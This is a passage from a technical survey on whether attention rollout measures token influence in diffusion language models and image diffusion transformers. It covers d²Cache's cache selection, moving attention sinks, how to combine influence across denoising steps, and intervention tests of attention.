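Rollout still retained some information about the input text. With unusually large weights removed, an image classifier trained on maps from other decoders had 27.9 percent accuracy in identifying which of 1,000 sentences had produced a Qwen2 rollout, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. Its accuracy was 76.5 percent when the maps used only three-step paths.

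### Average profiles and single prompts

Jin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Herasimchyk and colleagues, who found that rollout with a measured λ closely matches how influence varies with position. If replacement effects hardly depend on position, it is unclear how a profile of influence by position could be right.

Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence over about a thousand texts, while Jin and colleagues ranked tokens within one prompt at a time. Suppose that words near the end of a text have twice as much influence on average as words in the middle, but that in each prompt one word has fifty times more influence than any other. Position would then affect average influence but be of little use for finding the most influential word in a given prompt.

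The texts also differed. Herasimchyk and colleagues used ordinary documents, in which the next word often depends on the few words before it. In the lookup and recall prompts, Jin and colleagues scored words from the records and the filler text but not from the question at the end, where a position profile would probably rise.

The two studies agree that standard rollout gives early tokens too much weight. Neither tested whether a measured λ improves the ranking within a prompt. It might, but with a very small constant λ, rollout ranks the other tokens by their average attention from the answer position. Jin and colleagues tried that average as a separate score, and it did significantly worse than RIFT on eight of nine datasets. A better λ alone would therefore probably not close the gap with RIFT.

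## Rollout inside a cache for diffusion language models

*d²Cache*, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses rollout to reduce computation in diffusion language models rather than to explain their predictions. At every denoising step, it computes a rollout to choose which tokens the model should process again and which it can skip. The models run several times faster with about the same accuracy. These results could have other causes, so they don't show that rollout finds the tokens that matter.

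### Why stored keys and values go stale

Attention uses a key vector and a value vector from every position. A causal decoder can compute both once and store them in a KV cache. Because no position attends to later ones, adding a word at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged.

When a masked diffusion model replaces one [MASK] with a token, all positions take in slightly different content in the first layer, so their keys and values change from the second layer on. An exact computation therefore has to reprocess the whole text at every step. For a prompt of 72 tokens and a response of 256, filled one token at a time, the model processes 256 × 328 = 83,968 positions, compared with 328 for a causal decoder with a cache.

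Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen (2025), in *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs*, found that keys and values change little between most steps, though they change more in deeper layers. Approximate caches therefore recompute keys and values at only some positions and reuse old ones for the rest. *dKV-Cache* (2025) waits one step after the model fills in a token before storing its keys and values, and discards the whole cache at regular intervals. *dLLM-Cache* rarely refreshes the prompt, and within the response it refreshes the tokens whose internal signals have changed most.

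### How d²Cache chooses tokens

d²Cache treats masked tokens separately from prompt tokens and those the model has already filled in (decoded tokens). It scores each masked token by the model's confidence in its prediction, multiplied by a "certainty prior" that counts the known tokens nearby and gives closer ones more weight. By default, it recomputes the 32 masked tokens with the highest scores. These are the ones the model will probably fill in soon, and Jiang and colleagues found that a masked token's keys and values change fastest just before that happens.

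Rollout selects among the prompt and decoded tokens. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Run the model on the selected tokens only. They can attend to all n positions, using stored keys and values for the skipped ones, so each selected token gets a full row of attention weights.
2. Average the heads. Give each skipped token an identity row, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everything else.
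3. Add the residual connection and multiply the layers as in standard rollout, then take each token's column score.
4. Rank the tokens and take the smallest set whose scores add up to more than a share p of the total. The model refreshes these tokens at the next step.

The default for p is 0.1. Since the column scores sum to n, the chosen tokens in a text of 328 tokens need scores that total more than 32.8. The average score is 1, so 33 tokens are always enough, and a few tokens with very high scores could reach that total.

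### What the identity rows do to the scores

A skipped token's row puts a weight of 1 on the token itself. Adding the identity matrix makes this 2, and rescaling makes it 1 again, so the row is the same in every layer and in the final product. The token's column includes this 1 plus any weight from the refreshed tokens' rows, so its score is at least 1 even if no refreshed token attends to it. The average score over all tokens is also 1.

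In terms of the random walk described earlier, a skipped token is a trap, because a walk that reaches it never leaves. Suppose a text has four tokens, of which two are skipped and two refreshed, and the refreshed ones attend evenly to all four. At λ = ½, the column scores are as follows:

| Layers | Each skipped token | Each refreshed token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 28 | 1.9997 | 0.0003 |

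If the model had refreshed all four, each would score exactly 1. The whole difference comes from the identity rows.

This affects the next selection. If more than a tenth of the tokens are skipped, their scores alone can fill the quota of p = 0.1, so a refreshed token with a score below 1 can't be chosen again. It is then skipped for a step, which raises its score to at least 1. The formula may therefore partly rotate many tokens in and out of the refreshed set. A strong attention sink could still be chosen again at the next step. If the refreshed tokens gave 90 percent of their attention to one another, they would keep about 24 percent of their weight after 28 layers, and much of that could be on the sink.

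Masked tokens that the first stage skips also score at least 1, no matter how little attention they receive. The *d2Cache* conference poster (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the rollout stage as choosing among prompt and decoded tokens, so the code presumably leaves masked tokens out of the ranking.

### The maps from one maths problem

The claim that rollout "can effectively generalize" to diffusion models rests on maps from a single problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved it in 256 steps. At step 126, positions throughout the text gave most of their weight to the same few prompt and decoded tokens, and very little to the masked tokens. The maps also changed little between adjacent steps. d²Cache relies on this stability because it uses each step's ranking to choose tokens for the next. The maps in the appendix come from the same problem.

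Two of these three observations would be likely even if rollout estimated token influence poorly. The rows of a product of this many layer matrices tend to become similar, so most positions would favor the same tokens. Adjacent steps differ in only one of 328 input tokens, so almost any measure of attention would probably give similar maps. The pattern can change over longer stretches, since *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports sinks that move between steps.

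The low weight on masked tokens is more informative, because the formula does not require it when the model processes the whole text. But Jiang and colleagues did not check the scores by altering tokens and measuring the effect on the output.

### Speed and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues tested d²Cache on six benchmarks. MBPP and HumanEval contain programming tasks, Math-500 has harder maths problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has questions from many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with d²Cache.

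| Benchmark | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.6 → 79.2 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| MBPP | 38.0 → 39.4 | 52.0 → 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 45.1 → 48.2 | 56.7 → 61.6 |
| Math-500 | 38.4 → 38.0 | 45.2 → 44.6 |
| GPQA | 25.2 → 28.4 | 30.1 → 31.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.5 → 33.1 | 47.9 → 46.8 |
| Average | 43.6 → 44.4 | 51.4 → 53.4 |

Both models ran 3.5 times as fast on average, and Dream ran 5 times as fast when responses were 1,024 tokens long. But the speedup depends mostly on how many tokens the model skips, and skipping the same number at random would save about as much work, so only the accuracy can show whether rollout is a good way to choose which tokens to skip.

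The gain in accuracy is odd, because a cache only approximates the exact computation. The likeliest explanation is that Jiang and colleagues also changed the order in which the model fills in tokens. The baseline divides the response into blocks of 32 tokens and completes them from left to right, starting with the most confident prediction in each block. d²Cache has no blocks and uses the certainty prior instead. They tested the two changes separately on GSM8K, MBPP, HumanEval and Math-500, with these average scores:

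| Order of filling | Cache | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, no blocks | None | 36.0 | 29.0 |
| Blocks from left to right (baseline) | None | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Certainty prior | None | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| Blocks from left to right | d²Cache | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Certainty prior | d²Cache | 51.2 | 60.6 |

The new order's share of the gain depends on the baseline. It accounts for 14.3 of the 15.2 points gained on LLaDA over filling the most confident position anywhere in the text. Against the block baseline, it accounts for only 0.5 of 1.4 points on LLaDA and 1.2 of 3.0 on Dream. The cache adds the remaining 0.9 points on LLaDA and 1.8 on Dream.

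Those remaining points come almost entirely from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. With the cache, LLaDA solved six more problems and Dream twelve more. On the other three benchmarks, the cache changed each model's average by less than 0.1 points. With the block order, the cache raised LLaDA's average slightly and lowered Dream's. The cache seems to preserve accuracy on these tasks, but there is little sign of improvement.

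This breakdown did not include MMLU-Pro. In another test, where both versions used blocks and could fill several tokens per step, the cache lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 37.2 to 35.1 on LLaDA and from 47.8 to 46.1 on Dream. The new order therefore can't be the only reason the score fell in the main results.

### Comparisons with other ways of choosing

Jiang and colleagues don't compare rollout with raw attention or a random choice of tokens in either the main text or the appendix. In their closest test, on Dream, they multiplied only the first 5 of the 28 layers. The GSM8K score fell from 78.2 to 71.8 and the Math-500 score from 44.6 to 40.2, while scores on the two programming benchmarks hardly changed. This shows that the choice of tokens matters for maths, but not that multiplying the layers is useful, because a simple average of all 28 attention matrices would also include the upper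 layers. Using fewer layers also weakens the rota effect, as the four-token example shows.

Cheong, Son and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *EntropyCache*, although they were promoting a rival method. They rebuilt several caches in one program so that all shared nearly the same decoding rule. Their own method recomputes the masked tokens in a window of 32 and the 64 most recently decoded tokens. It refreshes the whole text whenever the model has just filled in a token with high uncertainty. They also tested a version without these full refreshes, which uses no measure of influence or uncertainty. The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks, with tokens per second in brackets.

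| Tokens recomputed | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.9 (12.5) | 55.1 (24.1) |
| Chosen by d²Cache | 51.0 (39.1) | 54.5 (74.0) |
| Masked and recent tokens only | 49.9 (55.7) | 54.6 (100.4) |
| The same, with full refreshes | 52.3 (45.4) | 56.2 (81.9) |

With the decoding rule held fixed, d²Cache no longer improved accuracy. Most of its loss on LLaDA again came from HumanEval, where it solved 11 fewer problems than the model without a cache. On four benchmarks with longer reasoning, it lost 2.1 points on LLaDA and 1.5 on Dream.

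The rule based only on recency matched d²Cache on Dream and came within about a point of it on LLaDA, while running roughly 40 percent faster. But d²Cache did better on GSM8K, scoring 78.0 against 74.1 on LLaDA and 75.4 against 71.3 on Dream. Refreshing some older tokens seems to help with maths, though a random selection of older tokens might help just as much.

Cheong and colleagues also varied p on GSM8K. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the share of positions that LLaDA recomputed from 9.3 to 20.1 percent, but accuracy rose only from 77.0 to 78.2. As a rough estimate, the extra 20 percent of the total rollout score was spread over about 11 percent of the tokens, so those tokens scored just under twice the average. For any of them that were skipped at the time, more than half of that score came from the identity row. The highest-ranked tokens may have scored far more, but much of the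 selection seems to depend on fairly small differences in score.

Rollout also takes time to compute. In a timed run on one GSM8K problem, choosing the tokens took 9.2 percent of d²Cache's running time, compared with 0.5 percent for the uncertainty check in EntropyCache.

### Influence and the need for a refresh

Even a well-controlled success would not show that rollout measures influence faithfully, because a cache's accuracy depends on the error caused by reusing old keys and values. If the model reuses an old value vector for token j, the resulting error in a head's output at position i is the attention weight from i to j multiplied by the change in j's value vector. An old key adds a further error by changing the attention weights.

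A token with an attention weight of 0.5 whose value vector has changed by 0.1 since it was cached causes an error of 0.05. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a change of 2 causes an error of 0.2, so it should be refreshed first. Rollout ranks the first token higher because it estimates only how much the model attends to each token, not how much the token has changed.

Nguyen-Tri and colleagues found that the most-attended token usually drifts least. Their cache, Elastic-Cache, therefore monitors that token's attention pattern. If even this pattern changes a lot, the other tokens have probably changed more, so the cache refreshes all the layers above the one where the change appears.

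How recently the model filled in a token predicts drift better. On GSM8K, Cheong and colleagues measured the cosine distance between a token's value vectors at successive steps. It averaged 0.617 at the first step after the model filled in the token, 0.083 at the second and 0.011 at the fortieth. *Polestar* (2026) finds that high-drift tokens near the block being filled cause a disproportionate share of the total cache error, and concentrates its refreshes on them.

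A perfectly faithful influence score could therefore be a poor guide to which tokens to refresh. The answer to a question about seven apples may depend entirely on "seven", but refreshing that token achieves little if its keys and values have hardly changed. An unfaithful score can also work well. Even refreshing tokens in turn, regardless of their influence, would keep any of them from being out of date for long, and a small error in the cache affects the text only if it changes which word the model chooses or when it fills that word in.

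A fair test of rollout would compare it with raw attention, drift and random choice as ways to select tokens for refreshing, with the same number of prompt and decoded tokens refreshed in each case. *FOCUS* (2026), a system for block diffusion models, includes part of such a control for its own selection method. Its top-ranked tokens gave better text than random or bottom-ranked ones at all three budgets tested.

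### Other diffusion systems

Rollout seems to be rare in other diffusion systems, even those that rely on attention. *DAPD* (2026) and *DAWN* (2026) use attention maps to decide which masked tokens a model can safely fill in at the same time. They link positions with strong attention between them, then look for sets of positions with no links between them. Rollout would suit this task badly because, if all its rows are nearly alike, it can't show which masked positions depend on each other.

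Rollout is hard to use in image generators that run fast attention programs such as FlashAttention, because these programs don't output the attention weights it needs. *ProCache* (2025), which speeds up diffusion transformers for images, therefore ranks tokens by the length of their value vectors, on the grounds that tokens with high attention often have longer ones. This substitute may not work in every transformer, since Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no such relationship for ordinary words in BERT and the opposite relationship for SEP.

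An older method for explaining generated images adds attention weights instead of multiplying them. *What the DAAM* (2022) sums the attention between each word of the prompt and each part of the image over all heads, layers and denoising steps. This gives one map per word for the whole generation, whereas rollout gives a separate map for every step. The sum doesn't trace indirect routes through other positions, but it avoids the contraction from multiplying many layers.

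## Attention patterns observed in diffusion transformers

d²Cache relies on a diffusion model's attention changing little between denoising steps, which Jiang and colleagues checked on a single maths problem. Other researchers have recorded attention in diffusion models more widely. They found that the tokens receiving the most attention often change during generation, so a rollout from one step may not describe the next.

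### Moving sinks in language models

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, by Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, covers LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a multimodal model trained from LLaDA. For every head, layer and denoising step, they averaged each column of the attention matrix to find how much attention each token receives. They count a token as a sink if its average exceeds that of the other tokens by more than 3. No token could meet this criterion as printed, because an average of attention weights can't exceed 1. If they summed the columns instead, a sink would need about four times the usual attention.

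Sinks appeared in all three models, and not only at the beginning of the text.

| Model | Typical position of sinks | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Punctuation, white space, end markers and [MASK] tokens | Often stay for several steps, then vanish; drift to the right as the model fills in blocks |
| Dream | Often the rightmost [MASK] | Shift to the left as the model fills in tokens, mainly in early layers |
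| MMaDA | White space, [MASK] tokens and prompt markers | Mostly fixed; most layers have no clear sink |

One sink in LLaDA appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. In some heads in LLaDA's deepest layers, masked positions attend to one sink and unmasked positions to another. Rollout would probably hide this difference, because its rows are nearly alike at that depth.

Rulli and colleagues also blocked all attention to the strongest sinks during generation. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, with the autoregressive Llama 3.1 for comparison.

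| Sinks blocked | Dream | LLaDA | MMaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 76 | 54 | 85 |
| 1 | 79 | 75 | 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 2 |
| 10 | 75 | 55 | 37 | 1 |

The diffusion models could evidently work without a token that received a lot of attention. But the test used attention from the previous step to choose which sinks to block, so it would have missed any sink that had just moved. For Llama, it chose sinks using only the attention from the last position. These differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap between Llama and the diffusion models.

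### Attention floating

Dai and colleagues averaged the heads before looking for sinks, as rollout does, and still found that the sinks moved between denoising steps. On one question, the main sink in LLaDA's lowest layer was near position 17 before step 14, near position 34 between steps 14 and 26, and near position 46 after that. They call this movement "attention floating". The dominant tokens in LLaDA and Dream also received a smaller share of attention than the first token does in Llama and Qwen.

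The two studies differ on which tokens become sinks. Rulli and colleagues found that [MASK] made up 37 percent of sinks in LLaDA and 32 percent in Dream. In the other study, line breaks made up 61 percent, end-of-text markers 29 percent and LLaDA's [MASK] only 2 percent. Averaging across heads may hide sinks that only a few heads share, and longer prompts would also reduce the proportion of masks.

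Dai and colleagues suggest that shallow layers use these tokens to organise the text, while deeper layers give more weight to content. In support, they found that the heads that attend most to the words containing an answer are mainly in the middle and deep layers. Standard rollout doesn't show this well because the upper layers barely affect R.

Their appendix contains one of the few direct uses of rollout on diffusion language models, under the name "attention flow". They gave each model ten documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth or tenth. In LLaDA and Dream, the region of high influence moved with the document. In Llama and Qwen, it stayed on the marker at the start of the text, as expected from the causal mask.

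This contrast is encouraging for rollout in bidirectional models, but the calculation isn't standard. The printed formula divides each column by its sum, although the rows already sum to 1. Every column of the product then also sums to 1, so all tokens have the same column score and a sink loses much of its advantage. Dai and colleagues don't state in the appendix which denoising step the maps come from, and they didn't check the maps by altering the documents.

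The researchers also credit attention floating with diffusion models' larger gains from retrieved documents. Adding them raised the average score by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. These models differ in their training as well as their attention, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

### A dedicated sink token

Sinks in diffusion language models have short value vectors, as SEP does in BERT. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 others. Value vectors averaged 2.36 in length for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. With these averages, a LLaDA sink that receives half of a position's attention supplies only about 24 percent of the summed length of the attention-weighted value vectors, whereas rollout would attribute half to it.

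Zhang and colleagues interpret such attention as an approximate "no-op". A head with nothing useful to add can attend mostly to a token with little content and leave the position's vector almost unchanged. A sink therefore lowers the real attention share below rollout's nominal λ. If a token with a zero value vector takes half of the attention, a nominal λ of one half falls to one third.

To stop the sink from moving, they added a special token to the input and trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use it. All other tokens can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. In the smaller model started from Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 44.7 to 55.5 percent on easy science questions (ARC-e) and from 35.2 to 48.9 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. The larger model gained much less, and a few of its scores fell. The token worked about equally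 well at the start or end of the text, and with its value vectors set to zero in every layer.

The zero-value version is an extreme case for rollout because the token adds nothing to any head's output but acts as a trap in the random walk described earlier. If every position gave the token 20 percent of its attention, standard rollout would put 92 percent of each position's weight on it after 24 layers. Dropping the token's column and rescaling the rows would repair the ranking in this example because all positions give it the same share. An ordinary moving sink is harder to remove because its column also includes any influence the token has as a word.

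### A rollout computed at one step

Suppose a text has 328 tokens, and in every layer each position gives 30 percent of its attention to one sink and spreads the rest evenly over all tokens. After 32 layers at λ = ½, the sink has a column score of about 99 and every other token has 0.7. If the sink moves at the next denoising step, the score at its old position drops to 0.7 and the score at its new position rises to 99. But if both sinks have value vectors close to zero, the content moving through the network hardly changes.

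A large change in rollout between steps may therefore have little to do with the model's prediction. Conversely, a sink that stays in place can make successive maps look alike even if the model has begun to use different words. Averaging the heads softens sudden jumps, which may be why d²Cache's maps were stable while Rulli and colleagues saw abrupt moves in single heads. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, should remove much of the problem.

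### Influence across denoising steps

Even a perfect rollout of one step would miss influence that acts through earlier steps. Suppose a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is [MASK], and its famous tower is the [MASK]". It fills in "Paris" at the first step because of "France", and "Eiffel" at the second, mainly because of "Paris". Rollout at the second step attributes "Eiffel" to "Paris" but doesn't trace "Paris" back to "France". Rollout has the same limitation in autoregressive models, because each word they write becomes input for later ones.

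To compare ways of combining steps, reduce the text to "France" and the two blanks. These are invented rollout rows:

| Step and position | France | First blank | Second blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, France | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step 1, first blank | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Step 1, second blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Step 2, second blank | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

There are at least four ways to estimate the influence of "France" on "Eiffel":

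| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Average over steps | (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.15 |
| Product over steps | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Chain through filled tokens | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.40 |

Using only the last step assumes that nothing important happened earlier. If a word was filled in at an earlier step, the last step's row for it is irrelevant, because the model no longer uses its prediction at that position.

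Averaging treats all steps as equally important and ignores any influence that passes from one step to the next. It also includes rows for predictions that the model discarded, such as its first prediction for the second blank. The sum in *What the DAAM* also ignores the order of the steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compares DAAM's maps step by step, which preserves the order but gives no total.

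Multiplying attention matrices across denoising steps assumes that each position's vector passes from one step to the next. In a masked diffusion model, only the chosen tokens carry over, and the next step computes all vectors afresh. With 256 steps and 32 layers, the product would also contain 8,192 matrices, so its rows would probably be indistinguishable.

The chain uses each word's row from the step at which the model filled it in, then follows any weight on words filled in earlier back to their own rows. This matches how the text develops more closely, but it assumes that credit for the choice of a word can be divided among other words. If the model would have written "Paris" without "France", the 0.6 assigned to "France" is too high, and rollout can't show this.

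No published study appears to have tested any of these methods by changing the input and comparing the results.

### Gated residual paths in image models

Unlike masked language models, image generators pass a whole noisy picture from one step to the next. This makes multiplying rollout matrices across steps easier to justify, but each step would need an additional weight for how much of the old picture remains. Calculating rollout within a step is also more complicated for image generators.

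*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT, which processes patches of a noisy image. Its layers need to know how much noise remains, so they receive the timestep as an extra input. Leaving out the rescaling of the input, the attention step is

x ← x + α(t) · Attn(x)

A small network computes the gate α from the timestep and, in models that generate a requested class of image, from the class label. *Dynamic Diffusion Transformer* (2024) gives the full update. If the attention output is as long as x before gating and points the same way, the gate acts like the scaling factor c discussed earlier, and the attention share is

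λ(t) = α(t) / (1 + α(t))

This is one half for α = 1, but 0.09 for α = 0.1. The path that stays at its own position through all 28 layers would have about 7 percent of the weight for α = 0.1, but only 4 billionths for α = 1. Standard rollout gives the same R in both cases if the attention matrices are the same.

Rollout is most clearly wrong at the start of training, when all gates are zero. No information then moves between patches, but rollout would still show nearly complete mixing. Even a separate λ for every timestep would be a simplification, because α has a different value for each entry of the vector.

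λ does not seem to have been measured in image diffusion transformers. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related measurements for SiT-XL/2, a DiT with 28 blocks. The average size of the token vectors grew from about 15.5 after the first block to 1,576 after the last, or about 19 percent per block if the growth was even. In the deep blocks, the vectors before and after a block had a cosine similarity above 0.9. These figures suggest that in those blocks, attention and the feed-forward network together add a vector at most about half as long as the existing one. Unless the two largely cancel, λ must then be well below one half.

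Xu and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how useful each layer's output was to later layers. The pattern differed visibly between high and low noise, which is further evidence against using one fixed residual weight for all steps.

### Text and image in one matrix product

PixArt-α and similar models bring in the prompt through cross-attention, in which image positions attend to words but the words don't attend to the image. With 1,024 image tokens and 20 words, the table C of cross-attention weights has 1,024 rows and 20 columns, so it doesn't fit into rollout's product of square matrices. One could put both kinds of token into a larger matrix:

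| | Image tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Image rows | (1 − λ)I | λC |
| Word rows | 0 | I |

But the words then keep any weight they receive, as the skipped tokens in d²Cache do. At λ = ½, the last block sends half of an image position's weight to the words, the block below it a quarter, and the next an eighth, so the top three blocks determine 87.5 percent of the result. After 28 blocks, almost no weight remains on the image, and rollout would attribute the picture almost entirely to the prompt, however much the patches depended on one another.

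FLUX.1 and Z-Image use joint attention, where words and patches can all attend to each other. This gives one square matrix per layer, so rollout can multiply the matrices across layers as in an ordinary vision transformer. At later denoising steps, though, the noisy image already reflects the prompt, so a patch may look influential because it contains content that the words determined at an earlier step.

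In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small PixArt-style models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". When the words were encoded as random vectors, two attention heads worked in sequence. One read the spatial relation from the first step and marked where the first object should go. The other, most active at steps 4 to 8 of 14, used those marks to link each region to the right shape.

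The relation word partly determines where the later head attends, an influence that rollout misses because it treats attention weights as fixed. Wang and colleagues found these heads by averaging their maps over all steps, but had to examine the steps separately to see the order in which the heads acted. With T5, a pretrained text encoder, the model took both the relation and the objects from a single token. The encoder had already mixed information from these words into that token, so a rollout of the image model alone could not separate their influence.

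### Sinks and similarity between steps

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, recorded attention for 1,618 prompts. In FLUX.1 and Z-Image, sinks tended to form at certain text positions, at the boundary between text and image, and in corners of the image. Position 7 of the text was the strongest sink in 13 percent of FLUX.1's heads, compared with 0.3 percent for the first position. A rollout over the prompt could therefore highlight the token at position 7, whatever that token is.

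In their survey, Su and colleagues report that attention sinks in diffusion transformers occur mainly in the middle layers, citing Flux-Schnell and PixArt-sigma, but the strongest sink head in Z-Image is in a shallow layer. Sinks also differ in how much they affect the image. Li and colleagues found that suppressing some sink positions had little effect on the models' scores.

Attention changes slowly between denoising steps. In *APT*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a cosine similarity above 0.92 between the attention weights of consecutive steps in most blocks of PixArt-α. The similarity falls as the steps get further apart. Early in denoising, attention is nearly uniform, so high similarity is almost guaranteed and rollout would show little difference between patches. Later, attention concentrates on fewer tokens. APT reuses attention patterns to save computation, but refreshes them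 every 7 to 10 steps.

Li and colleagues found that the strongest sinks at adjacent steps overlapped by 79 percent in FLUX.1 and 76 percent in Z-Image. Across a whole stage of generation, the overlap fell to 61 and 54 percent. One could probably reuse a rollout for the next step or two, but not for the entire generation.

### Markov-chain readings

Few studies apply rollout directly to diffusion transformers. For text, the published examples appear to be d²Cache and the document maps by Dai and colleagues. No comparable study of image or video generators seems to exist, though a few image studies use related mathematics for other purposes.

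Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat a single attention matrix as the transition probabilities of a random walk between tokens. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities after several steps, and after many steps these settle into a steady score for each token, which they call TokenRank. They used both to outline objects and improve image generation. *Repurposing Stable Diffusion Attention for Training-Free Unsupervised Interactive Segmentation* (2024) also uses repeated steps to find the region around a selected point.

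These walks apply the same matrix repeatedly, whereas information in the network passes through a different matrix in each layer. Erel and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix doesn't change a chain's steady state, only how quickly the walk reaches it. But in rollout, where the matrices differ between layers, changing λ can reverse the ranking of two tokens, as it did for "key" and "cabinets" in the earlier example.

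## Intervention tests of attention in diffusion language models

Nobody appears to have compared rollout in a diffusion language model with the effect of changing tokens. Jin and colleagues made this comparison for autoregressive models by replacing words in the prompt. The nearest experiments on diffusion models test attention from single layers or attention averaged across layers. Most come from attempts to make these models faster by filling in several tokens per step.

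These tests also measure different things. In "The capital of [MASK] is [MASK]", the two blanks depend on each other: if the first is "France", the second should be "Paris". Filling both at once is unsafe because the model might combine "France" with "London". If the prompt begins "This guide is about France", that sentence has a large influence on the answer because it determines both words. Filling in one blank then hardly changes the prediction for the other, so the model can safely fill both at once. An attention score could therefore measure dependence between masked tokens well but the influence of the prompt poorly.

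### Revealing one masked token

Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested the dependence between masked tokens directly. They ran the base versions of LLaDA and Dream on 100 problems from each of four maths and programming benchmarks, filling eight tokens per step. At five points in each run, they did the following:

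1. Of the eight positions the model was about to fill, take the one with the most confident prediction. Record how strongly each of the other seven attends to it in the final layer, averaged over heads.
2. In a copy of the text, fill in only that one position and run the model again.
3. Measure how much the predictions at the other seven changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

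This gave 3,500 pairs of positions for each model and benchmark. The table shows the range, across the four benchmarks, of the rank correlation between attention and the change in prediction.

| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Within each group of seven | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| All 3,500 pairs | 0.33 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| All pairs, attention weighted by uncertainty | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

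The weighting multiplies attention by 1 minus the model's confidence in the revealed token. If the model was already 99 percent sure of a word, revealing it gives the other positions almost no new information, however strongly they attend to it. But all seven pairs in a group share the same revealed token, so the weighting can't change their order. The rise to about 0.8 therefore shows that the score predicts which reveals matter, not which positions they affect. Uncertainty alone might account for much of the rise, but Sahin and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for it. The figures of 0.20 to 0.44, which are modest but clearly above zero, are the better guide to what attention contributes.

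One could apply the same test to rollout, because filling in a masked position changes one of the inputs whose influence R estimates. Within a group, the test would compare seven entries from one column of R, and these entries are nearly equal in a deep model. A rank correlation uses only their order, so tiny differences could still rank the positions correctly, but rounding errors could also change that order.

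The sampler that Sahin and colleagues built on this result, ADAS, lowers a position's priority if it attends strongly to an uncertain token already chosen for the same step. Where the original samplers filled at least four tokens per step, ADAS raised accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points on LLaDA and 10.5 on Dream. They also compared attention from different layers, using LLaDA on HumanEval with eight tokens per step:

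| Attention used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| First layer | 9.8% |
| Middle layer | 15.2% |
| Final layer | 20.1% |

The comparison includes neither rollout nor an average over layers. It may also favor the final layer, because Sahin and colleagues tuned the penalty strength on the same model and benchmark, apparently with final-layer attention. In the tuning runs at eight tokens per step, accuracy ranged from 9.2 to 21.3 percent depending on the penalty strength alone, a gap about as large as the one between the first and final layers.

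Using a single layer is also more practical. ADAS needs only the final layer's attention matrix, so the other layers can keep using fast attention implementations, and each run of the model takes only 3.1 percent longer. Rollout would need the matrix from every layer.

### Recovering a known graph

In real text, nobody knows exactly which tokens depend on which. *DAPD* therefore includes an experiment on artificial data where the answer is known. Each sequence has five random values X₁ to X₅, each 0, 1 or 2, and four sums:

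Yᵢ = (Xᵢ + Xᵢ₊₁) mod 3

Each sum is directly linked to its two inputs, and the inputs are linked to each other because the sum and one input determine the other. That makes 12 linked pairs out of 36. The researchers trained 30 masked diffusion models with eight layers each on such data and used the attention between two positions, averaged over heads and both directions, to guess whether they were linked. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a linked pair has higher average attention than an unlinked one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

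| Layers averaged | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last two | 0.93 |
| Last one | 0.92 |
| Last four | 0.90 |
| All eight | 0.87 |
| First four | 0.81 |
| First one | 0.73 |

Including the lower layers made the estimate worse, which is discouraging for rollout because the lower layers largely determine R in a deep rollout. Rollout would also give X₁ some weight at X₃, even though the two aren't linked, because X₂ is linked to both.

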